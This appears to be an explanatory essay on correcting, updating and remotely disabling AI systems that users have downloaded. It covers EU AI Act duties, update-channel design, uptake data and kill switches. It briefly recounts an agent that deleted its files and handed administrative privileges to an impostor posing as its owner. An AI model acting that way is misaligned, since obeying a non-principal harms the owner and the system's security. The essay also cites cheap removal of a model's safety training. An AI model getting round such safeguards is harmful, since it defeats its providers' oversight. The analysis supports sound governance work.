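# Updating and switching off downloaded AI systems without the user's cooperation

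## What correcting a downloaded AI system involves

Some companies keep their AI systems on their own servers and let people use them over a network. Others release the files, and people run the systems on their own machines. A provider is the company or person that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or publishes it. If the system turns out to have a fault, the provider can repair copies on its own servers without asking anyone, but it usually needs other people's help to repair the copies on their machines.

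Suppose an assistant that answers pharmacists' questions about medicines misreads decimal commas, so that 2,5 milligrams becomes 25. If the assistant is hosted, meaning that it runs on the provider's servers, an engineer can replace the faulty version for every pharmacy at once. The provider can also switch the assistant off while the engineer works. If pharmacies have instead downloaded the assistant to 10,000 computers, each copy keeps misreading commas until a person or a program changes that copy. The provider may publish a corrected version within the hour, but it will not know who has installed the correction unless the copies report back.

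### Model, weights, program and system

What people call "the AI" has several parts, and a fault can be in any of them. The model is the trained mathematical object that turns an input into an output. Its weights are the numbers set by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections in a neural network. The weights are stored on a disk as a large file, which does nothing until an ordinary program loads it, feeds it the user's text and uses the result. The AI system is the model, this program and anything else the provider has built around them, such as a chat window, web access or a filter that blocks harmful requests. The report gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

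Which part the provider has to replace depends on where the fault is. If the filter is too weak, replacing part of the program is enough. If the model learned something dangerous in training, that ability is stored in the weights. Repairing only the program leaves the ability in the weights file, where another program can still use it.

The division also shows how much control a provider gives up when a user downloads its system. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Perez, a law professor, points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, which the program that holds the email account carries out. Whoever controls that program can therefore prevent the sending by closing the account, whatever the model produces. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent (a system that acts through tools): the model, its connections to those tools, the server that runs the program,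 the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. The provider typically controls the model and the servers it runs on. Under local deployment, where the system runs on hardware that the user controls, the user controls those two as well. The pharmacy holds the file, runs the program and can cut the power, while the provider controls only what it built in beforehand.

### Updating, withdrawing, recalling and disabling

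Four words for correction recur in this subject. The differences between them matter for a downloaded system but hardly matter for a hosted one.

| Measure | In everyday words | Hosted assistant | 10,000 downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Replacing a version with a better one | One replacement serves everybody | Every copy needs the new version |
| Withdrawal | Taking the product off the shelf | The provider stops offering the service | New downloads stop; the 10,000 copies keep running |
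| Recall | Getting back, or out of use, what people already have | The provider ends existing customers' access | Somebody must delete or disable each copy |
| Remote disabling | Making a copy stop by an action taken elsewhere | The provider switches off its own server | Works only if the copy contains a mechanism for it |

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses "withdrawal" and "recall" in roughly these senses, and its definition of recall includes disabling a system's use.

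A provider can also restrict a model without shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a provider's options into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people may use the model, restrictions on its capabilities, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. In one of the paper's hypothetical incidents, a company learns that someone is using its model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company cuts the number of requests per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy, and lifts the limit several months later. It can exempt some customers because every request passes through a service it controls. Nobody meters a downloaded copy this way, and the paper excludes open-source models because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" there.

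### The argument in premises

The case for giving providers a forced update or a remote switch runs like this:

1. When a system proves faulty or dangerous, its provider must correct it or stop its use.
2. The provider cannot collect digital copies as a manufacturer collects toasters.
3. Some users will not install a correction, or stop using the system, when the provider asks them to.
4. Asking is not enough, because the provider's duty is to bring the correction about.
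5. So the provider needs a technical means of updating or disabling the copies that does not depend on users.

Premise 4 is easy to leave unspoken, and I-th much depends on it.

A toaster recall also depends on owners' cooperation. The manufacturer announces the recall and offers a refund, but some owners keep their toasters. If that is enough to meet the manufacturer's duty, a warning and a download link might be enough to meet a software provider's, and the comparison with recalls would not show that the provider needs a way to switch the system off without the user's cooperation. A defender of the argument can point to two differences between toasters and software. Someone who sends back a toaster no longer has it, but someone who "returns" a file may have kept copies. Manufacturers also can't repair toasters remotely, so nobody expects them to, whereas a connected computer can receive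 a repair overnight.

O'Brien and colleagues come closest to making the argument outright. They write that corrections work only while the model remains under the organisation's control, which both open release and theft end, and that developers should therefore "maintain control over model access". Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release (monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, discontinue the model) and observe that a developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats the impossibility of decommissioning an open-weight model as a source of risk in its own right.

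These works support the premises better than they support the conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues recommend looking for alternatives to open release, and Toh and Jain would keep the most capable models off public download altogether. Both remedies keep the model with the developer, which differs from building an off switch into a copy that users download. Perez comes closer to the conclusion by proposing a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at each site where someone can halt it. *Structured access* (2022) describes a middle course, in which the developer hardens a model that runs on users' hardware so that users cannot retrain it. Hardening can preserve the restrictions that the developer chose at the start, but it does not let the developer add new ones later.

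Three of the argument's premises are open to objection. Premise 1, the duty to correct, may be too broad. The duty summarised on the European Commission's *Article 20* page applies to providers of high-risk systems, who must take corrective action that can include withdrawing, disabling or recalling a system. Toh and Jain accept losing control of low-capability models, because the worst that an unprotected copy can do is limited. Premise 3, about users who fail to act, fits a small pharmacy better than a hospital with its own engineers, who may know better than the supplier when a change is safe. One can argue against premise 4 that responsibility passes to a user who was clearly warned and declined the repair.

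One objection to a remote off switch is that a user who controls the machine may be able to remove it. Another is that if the user can't remove it, whoever obtains its keys can shut down the system in 10,000 pharmacies at once. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, grant that nobody can roll back an open model or force an update on it, and they count this against open release. They still favour open release, partly because developers who depend on an outside provider may find that it has unexpectedly changed or withdrawn a component. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that shutting down or changing a model also conflicts with the stability researchers need to repeat one another's work.

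One can also accept that somebody must act but deny that it has to be the provider. Because a developer cannot revoke an open release, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) focuses on control through the choice of release channel, techniques for tracing which model a copy descends from, and the platforms that distribute models.

### Passive, unreachable and opposed users

Premise 3 covers three quite different situations.

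A passive user doesn't get around to installing the repair. The pharmacist sees the notice about decimal commas, clicks "later" and forgets it. She doesn't object to the repair, so an automatic update that she has agreed to in advance solves the problem.

Notices and automatic updates don't reach every copy of a downloaded AI system. A copy may be on a ship's computer with no connection, or on a laptop that appears on no customer list because an employee copied the files to it. Bengio and colleagues mention that people can store open-weight models locally or host them again elsewhere. A licence lease might work in these cases. It is a time-limited permission to run that the software must renew with a server, so a copy that doesn't renew it stops by itself. But the provider has to build the lease in before distribution, and it would also stop the ship's assistant mid-voyage when nothing is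 wrong with it.

An opposed user knows about the correction and resists it. This may be a fraudster who has removed the filter, or a research group that needs to keep the same version until its study ends. Either can disconnect the computer, and a skilled one can try to remove the lease check from the program. Resistance can be cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model, for less than $200 of computing. Only a lock that the computer's owner cannot break will work against such a user.

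How the 10,000 pharmacies would divide among these cases is an empirical question, and the choice of measures depends heavily on the answer. If nearly all the uncorrected copies belong to passive users, ordinary automatic updates would correct most of them, and the case for harsher measures would rest on the few that remain. Eiras and colleagues distinguish well-meaning users who miss a change in the licence from malicious ones who ignore it, but they don't measure either group. They also expect attackers to lose interest in old open models as better, more closely supervised ones appear. That seems only partly right. A fraudster may prefer an older model because nobody supervises it, and the pharmacist who clicked "later" on the update is still giving out wrong doses.

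### Can, must and may

Whether a provider can correct a copy is a technical question, while law and ethics determine whether it must be able to and whether it may do so in a given case. These answers can differ. A provider that has published its weights may have a duty to disable them but no means of doing so. A licence may permit the provider to end someone's use without giving it a way to enforce that decision. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* notes that terms of service signed before a download often do little to prevent unauthorised use. Conversely, the provider of a harmless game may be able to update every copy although no law requires it, and the provider of the pharmacy assistant may be able to change a computer whose owner has told it not to.

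Perez separates the technical means of stopping a system from the authority to use them. When Anthropic shut off two of its models for everyone in June 2026 after a US government directive, its ability to do so was not in doubt, and the dispute was over who should decide and on what evidence. Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agentic systems. Reported incidents are not a random sample, so these percentages are weak evidence about AI systems at large, but they do suggest that the means to stop a system and the authority to use them have to be supplied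 separately. Perez also surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in seven.

Permission is also a technical problem, because a copy that accepts remote commands has to distinguish the provider from an impostor. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger merely changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed him its administrative privileges.

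## What the EU AI Act requires when a system proves faulty

The EU duty to correct a faulty AI system comes mainly from Article 20 of the AI Act, which binds providers of high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or because Annex III lists its purpose, such as recruitment.

Suppose that in 2028 a company starts selling a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and 400 employers download it to run on their own computers. In March 2029 the company finds that the program marks down anyone who has been out of work for more than six months, which puts many women returning from maternity leave at the bottom of the list. The company emails a corrected version to all 400. After three reminders, 340 employers have installed the corrected version or deleted the program, and 60 have never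 answered.

### The provider's duty

Under Article 20 of the amended EU AI Act, a provider must act "immediately" once it has reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the Act, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Providers of high-risk systems must look for and correct biases that are likely to lead to discrimination, and the CV company has probably failed to do so. It must therefore act when its own tests reveal the pattern, without waiting for a rejected applicant to complain.

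The provider has four options, "as appropriate": bringing the system into conformity, withdrawing it, disabling it or recalling it. For the CV company, bringing the program into conformity means supplying a version that no longer penalises career gaps. Withdrawing it means taking down the download page and telling resellers to stop supplying it, which would change nothing for the 400 employers already using it. Recalling it means getting the employers' copies back, taking them out of service or disabling them.

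The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines both withdrawal and recall by a measure's aim. An email asking employers to delete the program is therefore a recall even if some of them ignore it and 60 copies keep running. This matters for premise 4 of the argument for a remote switch, that asking is not enough. Such a recall may still fall short of Article 20, which requires the "necessary" corrective actions.

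The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes at once and report the breach and any corrective action to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale. If a deployer reported the problem, the provider must investigate it together with that deployer.

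### When the duty starts

Article 20 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Definitions of recall and withdrawal (Article 3) | 2 February 2025 |
| Powers of the authorities (Article 79) and of the Commission over general-purpose models (Article 93) | 2 August 2026 |
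| Ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
| Stop control, correction and suspension (Articles 14, 20 and 26) for Annex III uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same three articles for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Older systems can stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. If the CV company had sold its first copy before 2 December 2027, it could go on selling the same type and model without taking on the high-risk duties, as long as it did not significantly change the design. This gives the provider of an old, faulty program a reason not to redesign it, though a small repair should not trigger the duties. For systems that public authorities are meant to use, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

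Some products may never come fully under Article 20. The amendments let the Commission limit how Articles 17 to 25 apply to a product whose own safety law already gives equal protection. They also move machinery out of the main high-risk regime, so machinery law governs how a faulty machine is corrected.

### What deployers and authorities must do

Employers, as deployers, must also monitor a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor. The company's email gives every employer such a reason, so an employer who reads it and keeps ranking applicants with the system breaches the Act. It is less clear whether an employer who never opens the email does too, though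 an unread warning may still count as a "reason to consider" that there is a risk.

Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which the provider writes. The CV company could use them to require employers to install safety updates within a week. An employer who ignored an update would then arguably breach the Act as well as the contract, even if no technical lock enforced the update.

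If the provider's own efforts fail, the authorities can step in. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 79* page, a market surveillance authority evaluates a system when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If it finds a breach, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less where other product law demands it. The operator has to "ensure" that it takes all appropriate corrective action for every system concerned that it has made available in the EU. If it doesn't, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include recalling the system.

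An authority has no more access to the 60 computers than the company, but deployers are legally required to cooperate with it and face penalties if they refuse. Article 79 is already in force, but an authority can use it only when a system breaches a rule that also applies. Until December 2027, it can use the article against a prohibited system, for example, but not against a CV program whose only fault is failing the high-risk requirements.

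The company may face a different regulator if it also developed the general-purpose model inside its program. The amendments by the European Parliament and Council put the AI Office, part of the Commission, in sole charge of such cases. If an operator fails to carry out a corrective order, the AI Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day.

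### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies build it into their own products. Article 20 doesn't cover such models as such. Instead, Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model poses a systemic risk and the provider offers commitments to reduce it, the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter.

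The recital on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page counts the Commission's requests among the means of enforcement. The Commission has begun with questions, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

It is unclear what recalling a model would involve, because Article 3 defines recall only for AI systems. By analogy, a provider would have to get the weights back or stop people from using them. That is feasible when a few companies hold the weights under contract, but practically impossible once the public has downloaded them.

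### Whether the Act implies a duty to build in remote control

No article of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to be able to update or disable it remotely. A provider might still need that ability to comply with the Act, and several passages support this reading.

The Act requires the provider to take corrective action "immediately". Sending out a repaired version is such an action, so the repair doesn't have to be installed immediately. The CV company can write to 400 employers within the hour, but an employer may take weeks to install the repair. If the Act required the correction itself to be immediate, only a remote mechanism would be enough.

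The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act let providers bring a faulty system into conformity, withdraw it or recall it. It defined recall as the return of a system to the provider. Lawmakers later added disabling to both the definition of recall and the provider's options. Since a recall can now consist of disabling a system, the separate option to "disable" ought to mean something more, most obviously that the provider itself turns the system off. But hosted systems are enough to explain the word, since their providers can disable them without a switch on anyone else's computer.

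Article 9 offers better support for requiring updates that don't depend on the user. It obliges providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Software companies know that some customers ignore notices. Automatic updates are a familiar technique, and for a program that is usually online, they are a small burden compared with the harm an uncorrected copy could do. But Article 9 also accepts informing deployers as a way to address risk, so a provider could argue that clear warnings are enough. It could also argue that a remote update channel is itself a risk, since an attacker might take it over.

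The Act comes closest to requiring a result in Article 79, which obliges operators to "ensure" corrective action for all the systems concerned. But the action need only be "appropriate", and the duty applies to every kind of operator, including importers and distributors, who could hardly have built an off switch into the program.

One argument against an implied duty is that the words "as appropriate" in Article 20 let the provider choose among four measures. The Act also relies on the provider to inform the deployer and on the deployer to suspend use. Lawmakers would have had less need to make deployers stop using a risky system if they had expected every provider to be able to stop it for them.

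According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people a deployer chooses to oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state. In the CV example, a recruiter who notices strange rankings can halt the program, even on a computer with no internet connection. The button doesn't help an employer whose staff have noticed nothing, and it gives the provider no access. Because the button serves a different purpose from a recall, Article 14 doesn't rule out a remote switch as well. The article does show that lawmakers could describe a stop control when they wanted one. Stopping a system in a safe state may be hard with a remote switch, since the provider of an anaesthesia system, for example, can't see from a distance whether a patient is on the table.

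The 2026 amendments ban systems built to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers any system that foreseeably produces such material without significant technical modification, if it lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported. These systems therefore need some means of correction to be released lawfully. In a recital, however, the European Parliament and Council add that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, and they cite open-source releases as an example. They expect more of providers that keep "effective control", for instance through a web interface. Lawmakers thus adjusted the duty to the method of distribution and did not require providers to choose a method that preserves control.

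On balance, the Act contains no general duty to build in remote control. But Article 20 requires corrective action "as appropriate", and a provider that relied on email alone will find it hard to call that choice appropriate if its program is nearly always online, can do serious harm and could have received automatic updates cheaply. It is unclear how far this argument extends. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission promises further guidance on the obligations of providers and deployers, and notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act's list of topics for such guidance includes Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26 but not Article 20.

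### Updates need planning too

A provider that builds an update channel may take on new compliance duties when it uses it, because an update can count as a "substantial modification" of the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a CV-screening system with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the provider foresaw such a change in its conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements that it completes before selling the system. A provider that wants to make quick repairs later therefore has a reason to describe them in that assessment.

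Even a planned update to one system can make another perform worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to decide how sensitive its alarms should be on the ward. The provider of the scoring system recalibrates it on newer data, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores that nobody tested it with, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The provider of the scoring system may not even know that the alarm system exists. A hospital therefore has good reason to want a say in when an update arrives, and a forced update would remove that say.

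### Private individuals

The definition of recall covers systems that a provider has made available to deployers, and a deployer is someone who uses a system for anything except a personal, non-professional activity. If a couple download the CV program to choose a nanny, and that counts as a personal activity, they are not deployers. On a literal reading, a recall would then not cover their copy, Article 20 would not require the company to notify them, and Article 26 would not require them to stop using it.

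Other provisions narrow this gap. The options to disable a system or bring it into conformity are not limited to copies that deployers hold, and Article 79 refers to all the systems concerned that the operator has made available on the EU market. Article 2, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, also leaves consumer protection and product safety law unchanged. The EU's general product safety law defines recall as applying to products that consumers already have. So the company may well have to warn the couple, but the AI Act doesn't require them to suspend use if they ignore the warning. If Article 20 makes remote correction more useful for any group, that group is private users, who can't legally be ordered to stop.

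### Free and open-source systems

Article 2 exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and share the software. An open-source program that sorts holiday photographs falls outside the Act, so its developer has no duty under Article 20 to fix it. The exemption does not apply if a provider places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or if the system falls under the prohibitions in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50.

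The Act covers high-risk systems even under an open-source licence because it protects the people a system affects. A woman whom a biased CV-ranking program puts last is no better off because its source code is public. The Act can also cover providers who charge nothing, since supplying a system in the course of a commercial activity counts as making it available on the market even if it is free. A hobbyist who posts a CV-ranking program may therefore fall outside the Act, while a company that gives one away to attract customers for its other services probably won't.

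Often someone other than the developer adapts an open system for a high-risk use. CERRE explains that a company that turns a general-purpose system into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. As the provider, it must correct the tool if it proves faulty. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must normally cooperate, for example by reporting known limitations, but not if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. The company responsible for correcting the tool knows the customers, but it may be unable to repair a fault deep in somebody else's model.

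Article 20 applies in full to an open-source CV program that falls under the Act, even if its provider has no list of users, some of whom will have altered their copies. Only the phrase "as appropriate" eases the provider's duty, and no court has yet decided how much such a provider must do.

### What a recall plan assumes

Neither Article 20 nor Article 79 explains how to run a recall. *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems*, by the AI ethicist Tartaro, adapts an international guide to consumer-product recalls for this purpose. The guidance builds on a paper from 2023 and treats recall as a last resort. Under this guidance, an organisation should decide beforehand who may order a recall, and should rehearse one. Its notices should give the reason, what recipients must do and where they can get help. During the recall, it should track how many copies it has reached and check that the corrections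 have taken effect.

For software and cloud systems, Tartaro lists remote deactivation, patching, rollback to an earlier version and restrictions on access. This list rests on the assumption that digital distribution makes correction easy, since nobody has to collect anything. Two well-known early cases seem to support this, though both involved hosted systems. Meta took its science model Galactica offline after three days in 2022, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the data protection authority. A device with no internet connection may instead need a technician's visit or a return to the supplier.

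The guidance's advice on traceability offers a partial answer. Organisations should be able to find every instance of a system in use, including where it runs and who is responsible for it. The CV company can do this only if it made employers register before they downloaded the program. Registration is much less intrusive than a remote switch, and without it the company could not have known that 60 employers were silent.

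### The 60 silent employers

Customers who don't respond may no longer be using the program. Suppose the company telephones the 60 who haven't responded and finds that 35 stopped using it long ago. Another 15 overlooked the emails. Seven bought the program through a reseller, and the company has no working address for them. The last three are large employers that have added their own feature for analysing video recordings of applicants and don't want a new version to overwrite it.

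That leaves 25 faulty copies in use. If each ranks 40 applicants a month, together they rank 1,000 people a month, or about 700 during the 15 working days an authority may allow for a correction.

The 15 are passive users, and the phone call may be enough. If it isn't, they now clearly have reason to suspend use, and the authority can pursue them if they don't. For the seven, the company has to go through the reseller, which is a distributor under the Act and must also act on faulty systems. The three large employers are in a different legal position. CERRE considers a very similar case, in which an employer adds video analysis and also uses the program on its existing staff, and thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. If adding the video feature is enough by itself to count as one, each of the three has become the provider of its own version and must correct that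 version itself under Article 20. The company still has to tell them about the fault, and its emails did so.

An automatic update would have corrected the 15 copies overnight, and probably the seven if their computers were online. It might also have broken the three modified versions during a hiring round. A judge deciding whether the company took the "necessary" action would have to weigh these effects. The judge might well ask why a program that was usually online had no automatic update that employers could postpone for a few days.

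## How software is updated or disabled from a distance

A provider can update a program remotely only if the installed copy contacts the provider's server. Firewalls often stop outside servers from opening a connection to a user's computer, so the copy connects at intervals to check for a new version. A user who disconnects the computer from the network therefore stops receiving updates, even without changing the program.

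### The update channel step by step

The update channel is the path by which a new version reaches an installed copy, including the check that it comes from the provider. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, divide the process on the user's computer into discovering, downloading, installing and applying the update. For the pharmacy assistant that misreads decimal commas, it might go like this:

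1. Version check. The assistant contacts the provider's server and compares version numbers. In 2009 Google's Chrome browser did this every five hours, even when the user had closed it. To spread the load, Google's servers announced a new version to only some of the browsers that checked.
2. Download. If the fault is in the filter, the new file may be small. If it is in the weights, the file can run to several gigabytes, and sending 4 GB to each of 10,000 pharmacies means sending 40 terabytes.
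3. Signature check. The provider signs the file with a secret key, and the assistant checks the signature with a matching public key that came with the program. A valid signature shows that the file comes from someone who holds the secret key and that nobody has altered it since.
4. Installation. The assistant replaces the old files. The new version usually takes effect only after a restart.
5. Rollback. If the new version fails, the assistant goes back to the old one, which means keeping a second set of weights on the disk.

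A valid signature doesn't prove that a file is the newest version. An attacker who controls the connection could send the pharmacy last year's version, which the provider did sign but which still misreads commas, or keep repeating yesterday's reply that no update exists. The Update Framework, an open design for update systems, guards against both attacks. Programs that follow it reject any version older than one they have already seen. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* also specifies an expiry date for the signed information about updates, so that a program can detect when that information is out of date. Because the ban on older versions also interferes with legitimate rollbacks, a provider that wants to withdraw a bad update usually reissues the old code under a new version number.

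### Update channels in AI products

Some AI models already reach users this way. Since 2024, Chrome has downloaded a small language model, Gemini Nano, to desktop computers in the background. The model can take up to 4 GB of space, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. On a Google forum for developers, Steiner explains that users won't know when the browser has updated the model, and that Google deliberately hides the version from scripts on web pages (Ellis and Steiner, 2025). A website that uses the model to summarise customer complaints may therefore get different summaries from one day to the next, and its code can't record which version produced them.

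Chrome can also delete the model. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome*, this happens when a company's policy disables the feature, or when the user hasn't met other conditions, such as using the model, for 30 days. Deletion can happen mid-session, while the model is still answering. An employer can therefore use a policy to disable a local model without the employee's cooperation.

Microsoft delivers Phi Silica, a small model that runs on the PC's own AI chip, through Windows Update, which downloads and installs new versions automatically. A PC gets a new version only if it already has the latest general Windows update. In 2026, Notebookcheck counted nine AI components on Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs, only one of which the user could remove.

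Programs for running open-weight models leave more of the updating to the user. On macOS and Windows, Ollama downloads its own updates automatically and installs them when the user clicks to restart. On Linux, the user has to run the installation script again. These updates replace only the program, so if a developer publishes repaired weights, even an up-to-date copy of Ollama keeps loading the old ones until the user downloads the new ones.

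Programmers often load models through a library, ready-made code that fetches the files from an online repository. Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example, checks for the newest version by default when it has a connection. A developer can instead "pin" the model by naming an exact version, and the library then keeps loading that version even if the provider publishes a newer one. A hospital that has tested one version has good reason to pin it, but it then stops receiving corrections automatically.

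### How many copies an update reaches

Suppose the pharmacy assistant's provider also let people run the model in other programs, and now publishes a correction. Of the 10,000 copies, 90 per cent come online within a month. Of those, 70 per cent run in the provider's own program, and 95 per cent of those have automatic updates switched on. The percentages are invented, but the sum shows how the losses add up:

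10,000 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 5,985

| Copies | Number |
|---|---|
| Corrected within a month | 5,985 |
| Never online during the month | 1,000 |
| Online, but running in another program | 2,700 |
| In the provider's program, with updates switched off | 315 |

If the provider removed the option to switch updates off, it would correct at most 315 more copies, about 8 per cent of those it had missed. Persuading the makers of the other programs to adopt its update channel would correct 2,565 more, if 95 per cent of their users also left updates on. On these numbers, forcing updates on unwilling users is the least productive step the provider could take, although a few of the 315 copies might belong to fraudsters who do more harm than many careless pharmacists.

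### What happens when people don't have to act

Duebendorfer and Frei measured how much the design of an update channel affects uptake. They used anonymised logs from Google's web servers, which record the version each browser reports when it requests a page. They counted each browser once a day and tracked the share running the newest version for 21 days after a release, excluding updates between major versions. The table gives the best result among each browser's four latest releases.

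| Browser | What the user had to do | On the newest version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Nothing except restart the browser at some point | 97% |
| Firefox | Accept a prompt with one click | 85% |
| Safari | Approve the update in the operating system's update service | 53% |
| Opera | Reinstall the browser, with about ten decisions along the way | 24% |

People had chosen their own browsers, so Opera's users may have differed from Chrome's in other ways. Duebendorfer also worked at Google. Even so, differences between users seem unlikely to explain a gap of 73 percentage points. Extra requirements also seem to slow updates. When Apple began to require a recent version of its operating system, the share of Safari users on the newest release after three weeks fell to at most 33 per cent.

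Firefox was ahead of Chrome for the first five days, probably because its prompt got people to restart. Chrome installed the new version quietly, and the update took effect only after people closed the browser. For an urgent fault, the best design may therefore be to install the update automatically and then show a request to restart.

Although Chrome's users couldn't switch updates off at the time, 3 per cent were still on an old version. Duebendorfer and Frei suggest that some hadn't restarted in three weeks, and that some internet cafés kept reloading the same old disk image. Firewalls may have blocked other updates, and a few users may have deleted the updater. The logs also exclude computers that never went online, so Chrome's 97 per cent is comparable to the 95 per cent in the pharmacy calculation. It doesn't apply to the 1,000 copies that stayed offline or the 2,700 in other programs.

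Car recalls allow a similar comparison between workshop repairs and repairs sent over a network. The US road safety regulator's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (NHTSA, 2025) covers recalls between 2010 and 2022. The major manufacturers had fixed 61 per cent of the recalled vehicles by the fifth quarterly report after a repair became available. The repairs were free, and the law required manufacturers to write to every owner they could reasonably trace.

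Many vehicle owners did not act on recalls or could not be reached. In a 2018 survey cited in NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), 40 per cent of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting a repair. One manufacturer found that around 45 per cent of owners with outstanding recalls might not have been receiving its notices.

By contrast, Tesla quickly repaired most of the 1,849,638 cars it recalled in 2024 because their software could fail to detect an unlatched bonnet. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) lists 1,662,188 of them, or 90 per cent, as repaired in Tesla's first report, filed one month after the company began notifying owners, and 98.9 per cent by the fifth. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla leads with 99% of recalls resolved via OTA updates in 2024* reports that software updates fixed 99.23 per cent of the 5,096,386 Teslas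 recalled that year. That leaves about 39,000 cars repaired in other ways, so almost all the cars in the bonnet recall must have been repaired over the air.

Comparing 98.9 per cent with 61 per cent exaggerates what the network achieved, because most Teslas are fairly new and owners of new cars respond better to any recall. Between 2018 and 2022, recalls in which the oldest car was at most three years old reached 84 per cent by the same stage, according to NHTSA, so a fairer estimate of the advantage is about 15 percentage points. Tesla also recalled 91 cars to replace a faulty horn pad, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V172* (2026) shows that 66 of them, or 73 per cent, had been repaired after five quarters. That recall was tiny, but it involved the same manufacturer and also suggests that fewer cars get fixed when a physical part has to be replaced.

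Even the bonnet recall still had 13,006 unrepaired cars in July 2026, nearly two years after it began. But NHTSA officials told GAO, the US Congress's auditor, that they were seeing more and more recalls repaired over the air.

A provider can sometimes reach nearly everyone without remote access if the state can put pressure on owners. After the recall of Takata airbags, which could explode and throw metal fragments into the car, Australia temporarily refused to register unrepaired vehicles. NHTSA gives the completion rate there as 99.9 per cent. But Australia had a register of cars and a regular occasion to check them, and nobody keeps such a register of downloaded AI models.

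### Disabling a copy

After an update, the pharmacy has a working assistant. If no fix is available yet, the provider may want to disable the faulty assistant, which it can do in several ways.

Canceling a credential, the digital key that lets a program use an outside service, cuts off the program's access to that service. This suits AI agents, which often run in one place and act in another. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. If the pharmacy assistant also orders stock from a wholesaler, the wholesaler can stop the orders by canceling the assistant's key, even if the assistant runs on the pharmacy's own computer. The assistant will still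 misread decimal commas, because it reads them without using an outside service.

A provider can disable downloaded copies of an assistant with a blocklist, which is a signed list of faulty versions. The assistant checks the list when it starts and shuts down if its own version is on it. If version 2.3 misreads commas, for example, the provider can block it and leave version 2.4 alone. A computer that hasn't been online since the provider added version 2.3 to the list will keep running it.

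Under a licence lease, a copy of the software stops unless it has renewed its permission to run. The provider can disable a copy by declining to renew.

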